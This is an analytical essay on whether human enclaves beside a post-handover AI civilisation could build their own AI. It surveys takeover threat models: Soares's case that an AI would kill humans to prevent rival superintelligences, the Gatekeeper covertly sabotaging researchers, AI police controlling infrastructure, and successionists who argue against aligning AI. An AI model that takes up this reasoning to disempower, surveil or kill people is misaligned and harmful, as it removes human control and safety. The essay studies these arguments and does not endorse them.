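# Whether Human Enclaves Could Be Allowed to Develop Their Own Advanced AI

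## What is a human enclave, and what would it be asked to give up?

A human enclave is a territory, on Earth or in space, where people who refuse to live under AI successors would govern themselves. The idea comes from speculation about a handover, the transfer of control over the world from humans to AI systems. The surrounding order is whoever holds power outside the enclave after the handover, whether AIs alone or AIs with the humans who joined them. No such enclave exists, but a few writers have sketched one or something close to it. Their sketches all include a rule against residents building advanced AI, usually superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task). Whether coexistence requires that rule is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on who the residents are and what the rule forbids.

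### Who favours a handover

A handover of control to AI could be peaceful, unlike the machine uprisings in films. In *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes the idea that humanity will, or should, give up control "gently, and by choice".

The strongest supporters are the AI successionists, who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium that one of them, the market researcher Dan Faggella, organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Successionists think AIs could become morally better than people, and that it would therefore be wrong to restrain them or even align them with human values. Faggella argues that if consciousness is the most precious thing in the universe, and humans just happen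 to carry it now, then a better carrier should take over. One lab researcher told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs trained on human text would keep the human spirit going.

Others expect a handover without much enthusiasm. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who called permanent rule by an AI "not my preferred outcome" but ranked it well above everybody dying, and saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. That number is rough, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared. Williams also writes that the general public strongly dislikes the idea, and that Anthropic's chief executive,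 Dario Amodei, has denied that he or the company supports it.

Human enclaves are possible only in the milder versions of a handover, where humans lose control of the world but survive. If Émile Torres (2026) is right, their neighbours could include many former humans as well as machines. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* objects that the label hides a larger group, who want posthumans to replace the biological species but intend to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or by uploading (copying a mind into software).

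One reason for such an order to offer objectors an enclave is that they never agreed to the change. People who end the human era for everybody arguably owe the unwilling some way to continue it. Giving up territory may also require little sacrifice in space, though it might not on Earth.

### A galaxy without AGI

The most detailed proposal is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who signs as KH. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. KH asks anyone who sets off this kind of self-improvement, or lets AIs outpace humans in some other way, to preserve the option for every human now alive to go and live in a world without AGI.

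That world is a galaxy. Nothing that happens elsewhere may affect it, and its inhabitants should probably be unable to see what became of everyone else. KH suggests picking a galaxy so distant that the expansion of the universe hides all outside activity, with the settlers spending the wait in cryosleep. They would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions close to present ones, adjusted to work without the many people who stayed behind. Before anyone chooses, the AIs must influence that person's thinking as little as possible and undo any earlier manipulation. Ideally, they would ask the person as he or she was before AGI arrived.

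AGI is banned forever inside the galaxy, except for an AI that does the minimum needed to enforce the ban. Outsiders may not step in for any other reason, even if the inhabitants waste their resources, turn fascist, run a vast torturing operation or are about to wipe themselves out with engineered pathogens.

The exception is large, because KH concedes in a footnote that the enforcer will plausibly have to stay more capable than the inhabitants for as long as the galaxy lasts. If it did not improve as human science advanced, it would eventually miss something. So "AGI-free" describes how people live there, but an extremely capable AI stays permanently and intervenes only to stop anyone from building another. KH considers the worry that such enforcers might develop interests of their own and claim most of the galaxy, and replies that anyone who thinks a self-improving AI would be wonderful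 for humanity can hardly also fear this. That reply works for enthusiasts, but it offers much less to the people who would move, many of them because they do not trust the AI.

KH leaves open what counts as AGI, and so whether a ban on it would stop people from uploading themselves, or from gradually adding technological parts to their brains until those parts do more of the thinking than the original tissue. KH would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent, provided they do it extremely slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that permits this. The post's tentative answer is to state the intention loosely and let the enforcing AI interpret it. That would give the AI a great deal of discretion, since it would have to decide which kinds of human development are still human, a far bigger job than looking for hidden data centres.

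Partly for this reason, KH suggests a ban of 100 or 1,000 years rather than a permanent one. It is easier to write a definition of AI that will make sense for a century than one that will make sense forever, and a time limit would suit people who might accept AI after a lot more thought. In another variant, each person splits into two copies, and one goes while the other stays. The AIs might also do a few favours, such as making death largely optional, supplying textbooks and a starting stock of technology, or acting as wardens of a democratic system. KH finds these additions frightening because each would change human life a great deal, and would want people to think hard before accepting any of them.

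KH estimates that there are on the order of ten reachable galaxies for every person alive, so a single galaxy for all the objectors together is a modest request. KH also counts a self-improvement process as a massive failure if anyone ends up with less than a thousandth of an equal share of all accessible resources. That minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy per person, so a hundred like-minded people could pool their shares and claim a whole one.

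In the post, KH gives less than a 1 per cent chance to a future in which each person keeps a share of that size, and thinks that AI developers will create alien minds that disempower humanity. The request is partly meant to make enthusiasts think concretely. Anyone who would let an AI take over the universe has to believe that it would correctly leave one galaxy alone for trillions of years.

### Gatekeepers, zones and sectors

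The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) had already imagined most of these pieces in *Life 3.0*, spread over several futures. His Gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would monitor people with the least intrusive surveillance that works. It might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them, and if necessary sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase the memory of their progress so discreetly that almost nobody noticed. Like KH's enforcer, it would not prevent great suffering or even extinction. Tegmark also gives the critics' case, which is that a Gatekeeper would permanently halt technological progress and that, if spreading life through the cosmos requires superintelligence,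 humans might never leave the Solar System.

The Gatekeeper watches over all of humanity. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", in which Earth contains machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, is closer to an enclave. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with general intelligence at or above human level. Life there resembles life today, with less poverty and better medicine. These zones exist because groups of humans banded together early on to forbid the sale of property in their area to non-humans, and because the superintelligences respect property rights. Tegmark is not confident that they would continue to respect them. The machines need nothing from humans, and even without force they could persuade people to sell, since a parent might well give up land to save a sick child.

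In another future Tegmark describes, a benevolent AI dictator divides Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as religious sectors, a wildlife sector and a traditional sector where people live off the land. Each sector has its own rules, but a few are universal, including bans on harming people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Tegmark expects gun enthusiasts to abhor the weapons ban and some scientists to dislike being unable to build a superintelligence of their own.

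The zones and the sectors differ mainly in who made the rule. Residents of a human-only zone keep AI out because they want it out, and KH's settlers choose their ban by moving there. In the sectors, a stronger power forbids everyone to build rival AI, including those who would like to. That makes the sectors the troublesome case for an enclave that is supposed to govern itself. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a summary of the book's twelve futures, includes one called Zookeeper, in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around and they feel like zoo animals. An enclave's founders would presumably want to avoid that.

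### Two kinds of dissenter

KH mainly addresses people who want no advanced AI in their lives and would welcome a ban on it. They might even want outsiders to enforce the ban, because one member's secret project could undo the whole arrangement. The problem for them is that the enforcer in KH's version is itself a superhuman AI.

Other people object to the handover but not to the technology. Vox reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a room full of successionists at the New York symposium that there was an option "where AI is just a tool for us". Carson was not asking for territory, but someone who shared his view, lost the argument and moved to an enclave would want powerful AI there, controlled by its residents. The ban would take away much of what this group came for.

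The groups overlap somewhat. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, defends AI as a tool but also supports caps on compute (the processing power used to train or run AI) to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre expects tool AI to remain an enormous industry under such caps. A dissenter with these views could accept a ban if the surrounding order set the limit high enough to allow such tools. People also don't reliably pass on their preferences. KH gives the choice to humans alive now, but their descendants would be born into a galaxy from which they could not see the alternative, and some of them will want to build AI.

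### Weapons, building and use

A surrounding order could forbid an enclave from holding weapons, building advanced AI, or using advanced AI. The four imagined arrangements combine these separate restrictions differently.

| Arrangement | Weapons | Building AI | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free galaxy | No outside limit | No AGI | None, apart from the enforcer |
| Gatekeeper | No stated limit | No superintelligence | Helper robots slightly below human level |
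| Human-only zones | No stated limit | Nothing at human level or above | Nothing at human level or above |
| Dictator's sectors | Total ban | No rival superintelligence | Plentiful, from the dictator AI |

People in the sectors use the products of superintelligence every day but may not build a superintelligence themselves. The AI-free galaxy has nearly the opposite rule on weapons. Its inhabitants may engineer a plague, but they may not build a machine that thinks as well as they do.

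The rule in dispute, here called the ban, would forbid an enclave next to a stronger power from building AI above a stated capability, or weapons of comparable power. It covers both because a sufficiently capable AI could design the weapons. The ban would not cover using AI, so an enclave could comply and still lease a highly capable AI doctor from outside, though the supplier could alter the doctor or take it back.

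### An enclave of two million

In this invented example, an enclave of two million people, about the population of Slovenia, occupies a stretch of coast on Earth with farmland behind it. It has an elected parliament, courts, police and a small coast guard. A million and a half of its people came to live without advanced AI. The remaining half million came because they would not accept rule by successors, and they include a few thousand engineers who trained large models before the handover. The enclave owns one data centre, which runs the hospital records, the weather forecasts and the power grid.

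Suppose the surrounding order forbids weapons beyond what the police and coast guard need. Both groups would lose the means to resist if their neighbour ever changed its mind. Under a rule against building advanced AI, only the half million would lose something they wanted, which is the chance to have a powerful AI that answers to them. Many of the other million and a half would be glad of outside inspectors, because their own police might not understand what the engineers were doing in the data centre.

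A rule against using AI would probably come from the enclave's own parliament, where a majority could vote, for example, to keep AI doctors out of hospitals. The surrounding order has little reason to care whether the enclave uses AI doctors, particularly if it supplies them, but it would care about the enclave's engineers because they might one day build a rival to it.

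## Why would a far stronger AI civilisation refuse to let humans build a rival?

A civilisation of superintelligences might stop even a few thousand engineers with one data centre from building a rival AI, though they would seem to pose little threat. The main argument for this comes from a debate about human extinction, not enclaves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it in a 2023 LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the replies include several estimates of the resources needed to keep humans both alive and harmless.

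### The argument from the next superintelligence

Soares asks why an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would destroy them. His main answer is resources, since the AI could use the energy in the biosphere, and the sunlight that keeps it alive, for something else. He then adds a separate argument about security, which has three premises:

1. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stops them.
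2. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but the next one they build could be a real problem for it.
3. Killing the people is easier than the alternatives. The AI could instead try to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they build next, or monitor them so thoroughly that it catches every attempt, even while they work to subvert the monitoring.

Soares therefore concludes that the AI would kill the humans, asking in a footnote, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The conclusion also assumes that the AI is indifferent to people, because otherwise it might accept some trouble to keep them alive. Soares acknowledges this in the comments and concedes that his post doesn't by itself show that everyone will die.

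An enclave can do little about the second and third premises, which concern the AI's strength and costs, but it can try to make the first one false. Promising not to build AI would not be enough, because the first premise is about what people are able to do, and the hypothetical enclave of two million has engineers who know how to build it. If Soares is right, the enclave may be left alone only if outsiders can independently verify that its people are unable to build AI.

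One commenter disputes the second premise, arguing that a superintelligence is far better than humans at building superintelligences, so its own successors should worry it more than anything humans produce. On this view, a human project would matter only if progress were fast up to superintelligence and then slowed, so that latecomers could catch up. Another commenter replies that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first objection is a good argument against an enclave overtaking its neighbour, at least while the neighbour keeps improving. But a rival could do serious damage without being an equal, and a civilisation planning to last for billions of years would have to consider whether its lead would last that long.

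### A contented neighbour

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they imagine an AI that wants only a solar system or a galaxy, and humans who don't want to compete for it. They write that the AI may still see people as a source of threats, because people could build a superintelligence that does compete.

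This version matters more for enclaves than the 2023 one. An AI civilisation that sets land aside for objectors presumably isn't indifferent to them, and it may have all the resources it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with a single thing to protect forever would have reason to keep building defences. Such a civilisation could therefore be content and still refuse to let the enclave build AI.

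Even a tolerant AI civilisation might refuse. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the same supplement, describes a "cosmic paradox of tolerance": people who want a varied universe can't hand it to a mind that would kill its neighbours or prevent any from arising. The paper presents this as a warning to humans about AI, but an AI civilisation could apply the same reasoning to the enclave, whose engineers might be peaceful and still lose control of what they built.

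### Police instead of extermination

In reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main drawback of sparing them is delay, since industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year.

Christiano also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. Soares may still be right that killing is easier, but the difference is so small that a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh it. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people happily spend more than that on respecting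 gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Another commenter suggested that the order could keep several superintelligent AI police for every human, and that they would not need much energy compared with what the humans' own bodies use. The police could also staff the human habitat and control its technical infrastructure.

That estimate is easy to check for the enclave of two million. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so the residents together use about 200 megawatts. If policing them took ten times as much, it would use two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 190,000 times larger, so policing the enclave would take a tiny fraction of the power available to an order that captured most of the Sun's light.

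Both replies work fairly well as arguments against extermination, but they give much less support to an enclave that wants its own AI. Police who control the technical infrastructure also control the data centre, and their purpose is to stop anyone from using it to build a rival. Christiano doesn't say how the order would spend his trillionth, and strong defences or distance might do part of the police's work. But anyone who uses the commenter's police to explain how humans could survive beside a superintelligence is assuming something very like the ban.

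The ban could still be narrow. The same commenter thinks the order would need few resources to avoid confining humans to the solar system or holding them at a low level of technology. A cruder suggestion elsewhere in the thread is that a superintelligence could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a rival any time soon. Its proposer admits that most of those people depend on global supply chains and might die as a result. Careful policing would let the invented enclave keep its hospital records and power grid, because the police would need to stop only one kind of project.

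### The price of tolerating, policing and removing

The surrounding order can let the enclave build what it likes, police it, or remove it. The example below expresses the loss from each option in trillionths of everything the order will ever have.

Keeping Earth livable takes 1,000 trillionths of the order's resources, the top of Christiano's range, whether two million people live there or eight billion. Policing the enclave takes another trillionth and leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that it builds a dangerous rival anyway. Two other numbers are invented: a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unpoliced enclave builds such a rival, and a tenth of everything as the share the order would then lose. Removal is assumed to take no resources, which favours the case for it.

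| Cost to the order (trillionths) | Tolerate | Police | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Earth livable | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss to a rival | 100,000,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 100,001,000 | 1,101 | 0 |

Removing the enclave takes the fewest resources, so an AI civilisation indifferent to the enclave would choose that, as Soares says. It would police the enclave instead if it valued the enclave's existence at more than 1,101 trillionths, or about a billionth, of its resources. On Christiano's scale, that is like humanity spending $110,000 a year to keep two million people alive nearby. If keeping Earth livable takes one trillionth of the civilisation's resources, the bottom of Christiano's range, the threshold falls to 102 trillionths, or about $10,000 a year.

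The order would lose about 90,000 times as much by tolerating the enclave as by policing it. Valuing the residents more highly doesn't close that gap, because they survive under either policy. To justify tolerating the enclave, the order would have to separately value their freedom to build AI at more than a ten-thousandth of everything it has, the equivalent of $10 billion a year.

The conclusion does not depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the enclave's chance of building a rival were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss from toleration would still be 10,000 trillionths, compared with 101 trillionths for policing and the remaining risk. With the other figures fixed, toleration has the smaller expected loss only when the chance falls to about one in a billion. An order could be confident that the chance was that low for a community of farmers, but hardly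 for a few thousand people who trained large models before the handover.

The first row of the table changes if the objectors can live in space. KH estimates that there are ten reachable galaxies per person, so one galaxy is about 12 trillionths of the total. Giving the objectors their own galaxy would then take far fewer resources than the top of Christiano's range for keeping Earth livable for them.

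### Would the order care even that much?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to refuse humans even a tiny share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he considers a Dyson shell, a structure built around the Sun to capture its energy. Leaving a hole in the shell for Earth would mean giving up about 450 trillionths of that energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

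Christiano had already challenged this pessimism in an exchange with Soares, reprinted in the LessWrong post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024). He argues that humans give much more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. He says it would be odd to be confident that AIs will care a million times less, especially since developers train them to imitate people and to be kind to them. A millionth of the AIs' resources would be about 900 times the resources that policing would require.

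Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. He thinks people who met a young alien species would be tempted to improve it according to human ideas, and that an AI might do the same to humans. By the end of the exchange he took more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them in a direction it preferred. That would be bad for an enclave, since the police who looked for hidden data centres would be well placed to do the warping. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the 2025 supplement, answers "Not in the way that matters", and argues that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice.

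Christiano and Soares can't settle whether AIs would care enough to preserve humanity as a whole, because they don't know what future AIs will want. The question is narrower for an enclave. A civilisation that has given up territory for one has already shown that it cares enough to provide most of the resources required, and policing the enclave would add only about a tenth to that. If the civilisation includes people who merged with machines and have relatives in the enclave, it probably cares enough to give up a good deal more than a billionth of its resources. It might then protect the residents very conscientiously and still never let them train a large model.

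### The dangerous early years

All these calculations assume an AI civilisation that is already secure and very rich. Christiano himself says a weaker AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict, because it might have no other way to be sure they were harmless.

Policing also takes a larger share of resources for an order still confined to Earth. Humanity today uses roughly 20 terawatts, so the two gigawatts needed to police the enclave would be about a ten-thousandth of an economy that size. That share roughly equals the expected loss from tolerating the enclave, as given in the table. Removing the enclave would look much more attractive, and the order's police would probably be worse at their job.

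Ryan Greenblatt allows for this danger in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He broadly agrees with Christiano that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of long-run resources, but he thinks an AI without total dominance might exterminate most people to keep power. He guesses that the takeover itself, including such killing, would kill about 25 per cent of people on average if industrial growth had not already wiped everyone out. He expects about half of humanity to die from all causes after a takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions.

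A reply from John Clark Levin (2026) centres on human resistance. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and then lets the rest live, because the survivors would have to pose almost no inconvenience. Levin puts the overall chance of extinction, or of a few people being kept in zoo-like conditions, at 29 per cent. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

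Levin describes a violent takeover, and a peaceful handover might avoid the fight. His point about survivors still applies to an enclave founded soon after control changes hands, when its engineers' skills would be closest to the state of the art and the AI civilisation would be least sure of itself. The founders might therefore have to give up their AI programme at once, before they had any evidence about how the AI civilisation would behave later.

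Both writers also give reasons to distrust neat comparisons of losses like the one in the table. Levin notes that when current AIs defy people, they have often lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might not weigh what it stood to lose at all. Greenblatt points out that large organisations rarely act on very minor priorities, even those that take few resources. Impatience could also make the AI's losses much larger. If a month's delay meant losing a millionth of what it valued, keeping Earth livable would mean giving up a thousand times as much.

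### When AIs fight each other

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A civilisation as a whole gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but one side in a war might gain a much larger share of everything by doing so. The slight delay from sparing humans could then become a serious handicap.

War would also make a small rival much more important. Suppose two AI blocs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and an AI built in the enclave could raise one bloc's chance to 51 per cent. That extra percentage point is worth, in expectation, a hundredth of all future resources, about nine million times the resources used for policing in the earlier example. One bloc might offer the engineers chips and protection, while the other would have a strong reason to attack before they finished.

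Even an enclave that built nothing would worry both blocs, since either could hide a project of its own there. Policing the enclave might not solve this, because each bloc would see a force supplied by the other as a garrison. Both might prefer to enforce a ban together, but they would have to cooperate while preparing to fight each other.

The residents might do better as allies than by building a rival. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people partly to keep human allies for a transitional period. That would give an enclave some bargaining power even without its own AI, perhaps through its territory or its people's labour, but only while that period lasts. Soares expects it to be brief because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

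Competition could also reduce whatever goodwill the AIs began with. A commenter in the 2024 collection argues that AIs that are better at seizing resources will multiply, and that slight concern for humans will disappear unless the AIs learn to coordinate early. Another replies that an AI intent on long-run power can still care a little about people, though in an all-out race it might not be able to spare the resources to save them.

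A commenter under Soares's original post compares the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still subdued the peoples they met. The commenter expects the AIs to disempower humans in the same way and eventually negotiate peace among themselves. Neither bloc would then need the enclave's help, and both would have a reason to shut down any AI the enclave had built during the war.

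## Would a ban still be needed if the enclave were far away or unable to attack?

Soares argues for disarming people because he assumes that the next superintelligence they build could be a real problem for the AIs already in power. It would be much less of a problem if it couldn't reach those AIs or get through their defences. That depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking takes fewer or more resources than defending. If defending takes few enough resources, each community could perhaps hold whatever technology it liked, and the ban would be unnecessary.

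### The case for leaving distant neighbours alone

If a defender could stop any attack with a tenth of the resources the attacker used, the surrounding order could let a small enclave's engineers build whatever they wanted. Even if an enclave with a millionth of the order's resources put everything it had into an attack, the order could stop it with a ten-millionth of its own. The same ratio would do little to protect the enclave, because a neighbour with a million times its resources could still overwhelm it.

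Distance may favour defenders far more than that. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, expects fundamental physics to give defenders the advantage, though he finds it hard to say how large it would be. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he suggests surrounding a star system with a massive debris field, which would destroy anything that arrived at the speed of light.

Distance may also remove reasons to fight. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher says he thinks isolation would make war between space colonies less likely, since they wouldn't compete for the same resources. He asks why anyone should care what the neighbours are doing 200 light years away. Émile Torres is more pessimistic, and argued in 2018 that the colonies could fall into the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes described, because no government could keep the peace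 between them. Torres expected the colonists to evolve into different species, lose touch with each other and build weapons of enormous range.

An enclave on Earth's coast gets none of these benefits, so the hopeful case applies mainly to enclaves in space. Even there, it mostly concerns invasion. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research organisation Forethought assumes that invasion is hopeless and still finds three large externalities, or harms that one community imposes on others. A single rogue star system could set off a disaster that destroys everyone, waste resources in a race to claim them, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Strong defences would make it harder for outsiders to stop that suffering.

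### Weapons that no defence can stop

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would happen if the urn also contained a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks it is lucky that these are very hard to make.

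Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

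He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. At that rate, the invented enclave of two million would have at least two such people. In one of his scenarios, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. But a plague would not hurt an order made up entirely of machines, so how serious this threat is depends on how many neighbours still have biological bodies.

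Bostrom sees extremely effective policing within states, combined with strong global governance, as the only general protection. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that feed software looking for suspicious activity. He doesn't judge whether such a system would be worth having overall, since it could also help a despot stay in power. But he thinks a state that refused the necessary safeguards, even out of respect for freedom or privacy, would be a delinquent, much like a failed state that shelters pirates. An enclave could govern itself admirably and still fit that description because it declined to monitor its engineers.

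None of this is specific to AI, but Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) connect it to AI in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They expect advanced AI to speed up innovation dramatically, including innovations that put the means of global destruction in many hands. An enclave with its own superintelligence might draw a black ball before anyone outside knew what to look for. Without a superintelligence, its scientists would probably make the same discovery much later, if at all.

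### A small risk, repeated

A distant enclave would be dangerous only if the harm it caused could reach other people. Stone lists possible examples in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, including self-replicating spacecraft that hunt down civilisations and strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. The clearest example is vacuum decay, in which a great concentration of energy would tip a small region of space into a more stable state. The change would tear apart all matter in its path, and it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or defend against it. Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 per cent. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

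If each community has a chance p of causing such a disaster in a given century, the chance that none of n independent communities does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the risk per century is about 10 per cent with 100 communities and about 63 per cent with 1,000. The risk also accumulates over time, so a single community with the same p would reach about 63 per cent over 1,000 centuries.

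Stone concludes that a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems would almost certainly destroy itself eventually. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries of this risk every century. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent per century, each system would have to limit its own risk to one in ten trillion. Nobody would need to be malicious. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, even a very unwise decision becomes likely, because only one of them has to misjudge the evidence.

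The arithmetic is right only if the risks from each community are independent. But the communities all share the same physics, so if vacuum decay is impossible, none of them can cause it, however many there are. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that triggering it is physically possible, and that if it is, each community has a four-in-a-thousand chance of doing so per century. The average risk from one community is still one in a thousand per century, but the total risk can never exceed 25 per cent. If the communities also ran the same AI and always made the same choices, a thousand of them would be no more dangerous than one.

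| Number of communities | Risk per century if independent | Risk if physics permits it with 25% probability | Risk if all act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 25.0% | 0.1% |

Stone says one of the strongest arguments against his worry is that civilisations might not diverge. They might all arrive at the same moral truths, or at least agree not to endanger the universe. He has also become less sure that the dangers exist. In his first essay he thought it extremely likely that something on his list was both real and capable of ending a galactic civilisation. In his second he puts the chance at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. Limited agreement would be enough to help an enclave, because its founders disagree with their neighbours about who should govern but are presumably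 no more likely than anyone else to want to destroy all matter.

The risk might not stay constant either. If a community's risk was one in a thousand in the first century and halved every century after that as the community grew wiser, its total risk over all time would be only about one in 500. A thousand such communities would still have an 86 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The risk could also rise, for instance if the dangerous technology became cheaper.

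How much risk a single enclave adds depends largely on what other communities are allowed to do. If 999 others are already free to run the same 0.1 per cent risk, the enclave raises the total by only about 0.04 percentage points. If all the others are under strict control, the enclave's 0.1 per cent is the entire risk. Stone's argument is therefore a good reason for a rule that binds every community, including the surrounding order's own colonies, but a poor reason for singling out the humans.

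The rule could restrict resources instead of AI. Stone suggests limiting each civilisation to less than a disaster would require, which for vacuum decay might be the energy of a star. An enclave with one data centre has far less energy than that. But the limit would fail if a superintelligence found a method that needed less energy, or if another kind of disaster needed hardly any. Stone worries, for example, about "memetic hazards", ideas so contagious and harmful that they could bring down a civilisation.

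Danaher distrusts this way of arguing altogether. He says that if people had to act on any minimally plausible catastrophe, many daily activities would also call for extreme caution. His objection is fair against a ban justified by the risk of vacuum decay today, when nobody knows whether it can happen. The objection would be weaker after a handover if the AIs had worked out the physics. Forethought expects a civilisation to have a very good idea of which of these dangers are real before it expands beyond the solar system.

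Distance would protect outsiders from vacuum decay only if the expansion of the universe were carrying them and the enclave apart too fast for light to cross the gap. The destruction would reach a neighbour 200 light years away in 200 years. The AI-free galaxy in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* might be remote enough, and outsiders would then have no security reason to keep AGI out of it.

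### Claiming everything unclaimed

A community could also harm its neighbours by taking unclaimed resources first. Forethought describes a race in which people "burn the cosmic commons", using up the energy of stars to launch more probes or push them closer to the speed of light. The winners might be "locust" cultures that care only about acquiring and consuming more. Forethought isn't sure how much the race would waste, since nobody knows whether a civilisation could harvest most of a star's energy quickly.

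Expansion by one community can also reduce another's defensive advantage. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to space resources could very quickly outgrow those without it, eventually leaving them powerless in a conflict. If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, two communities with equal resources are safe from each other. But if one stays the same size while the other keeps doubling, the smaller one is no longer safe after little more than three doublings. It could then lose everything, even if it was never attacked while it could still defend itself.

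An enclave that keeps to its own territory poses no threat of this kind, whatever it builds there. Forethought considers probes harmless if they travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating technology. The surrounding order could therefore control launches without restricting the laboratories. But it would have to be confident that the enclave's AI couldn't launch something unnoticed, and it might not be if the AI were superintelligent.

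### An enforcer in every colony

Forethought proposes to deal with all three externalities by placing an enforcer inside each colony. The enforcer is named after Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligence with a similarly narrow job. Forethought found the idea in a supplement to *AI 2040*, which mentions it in passing as a way of enforcing property rights.

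The enforcer has to be local because news travels too slowly. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than intervene. Empires on Earth, by comparison, have held together with communication delays of up to about three months.

The nightwatchman would always keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in its star system. It could monitor industry, audit compute use and stop any probe that didn't carry a copy of itself. It would prevent residents from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies if the parties asked it to, and it might collect taxes for public goods. Forethought wants it to otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves however they wish.

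Under this plan, residents might be able to build a superintelligence. The nightwatchman would watch for new ones and ensure that each was either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. This is looser than the ban and might suit the engineers in the enclave of two million, who could have a powerful AI of their own as long as it could never overpower the outsiders' AI. But if the nightwatchman might fail to contain a new superintelligence, it would have to forbid it, which would put the engineers back under the ban.

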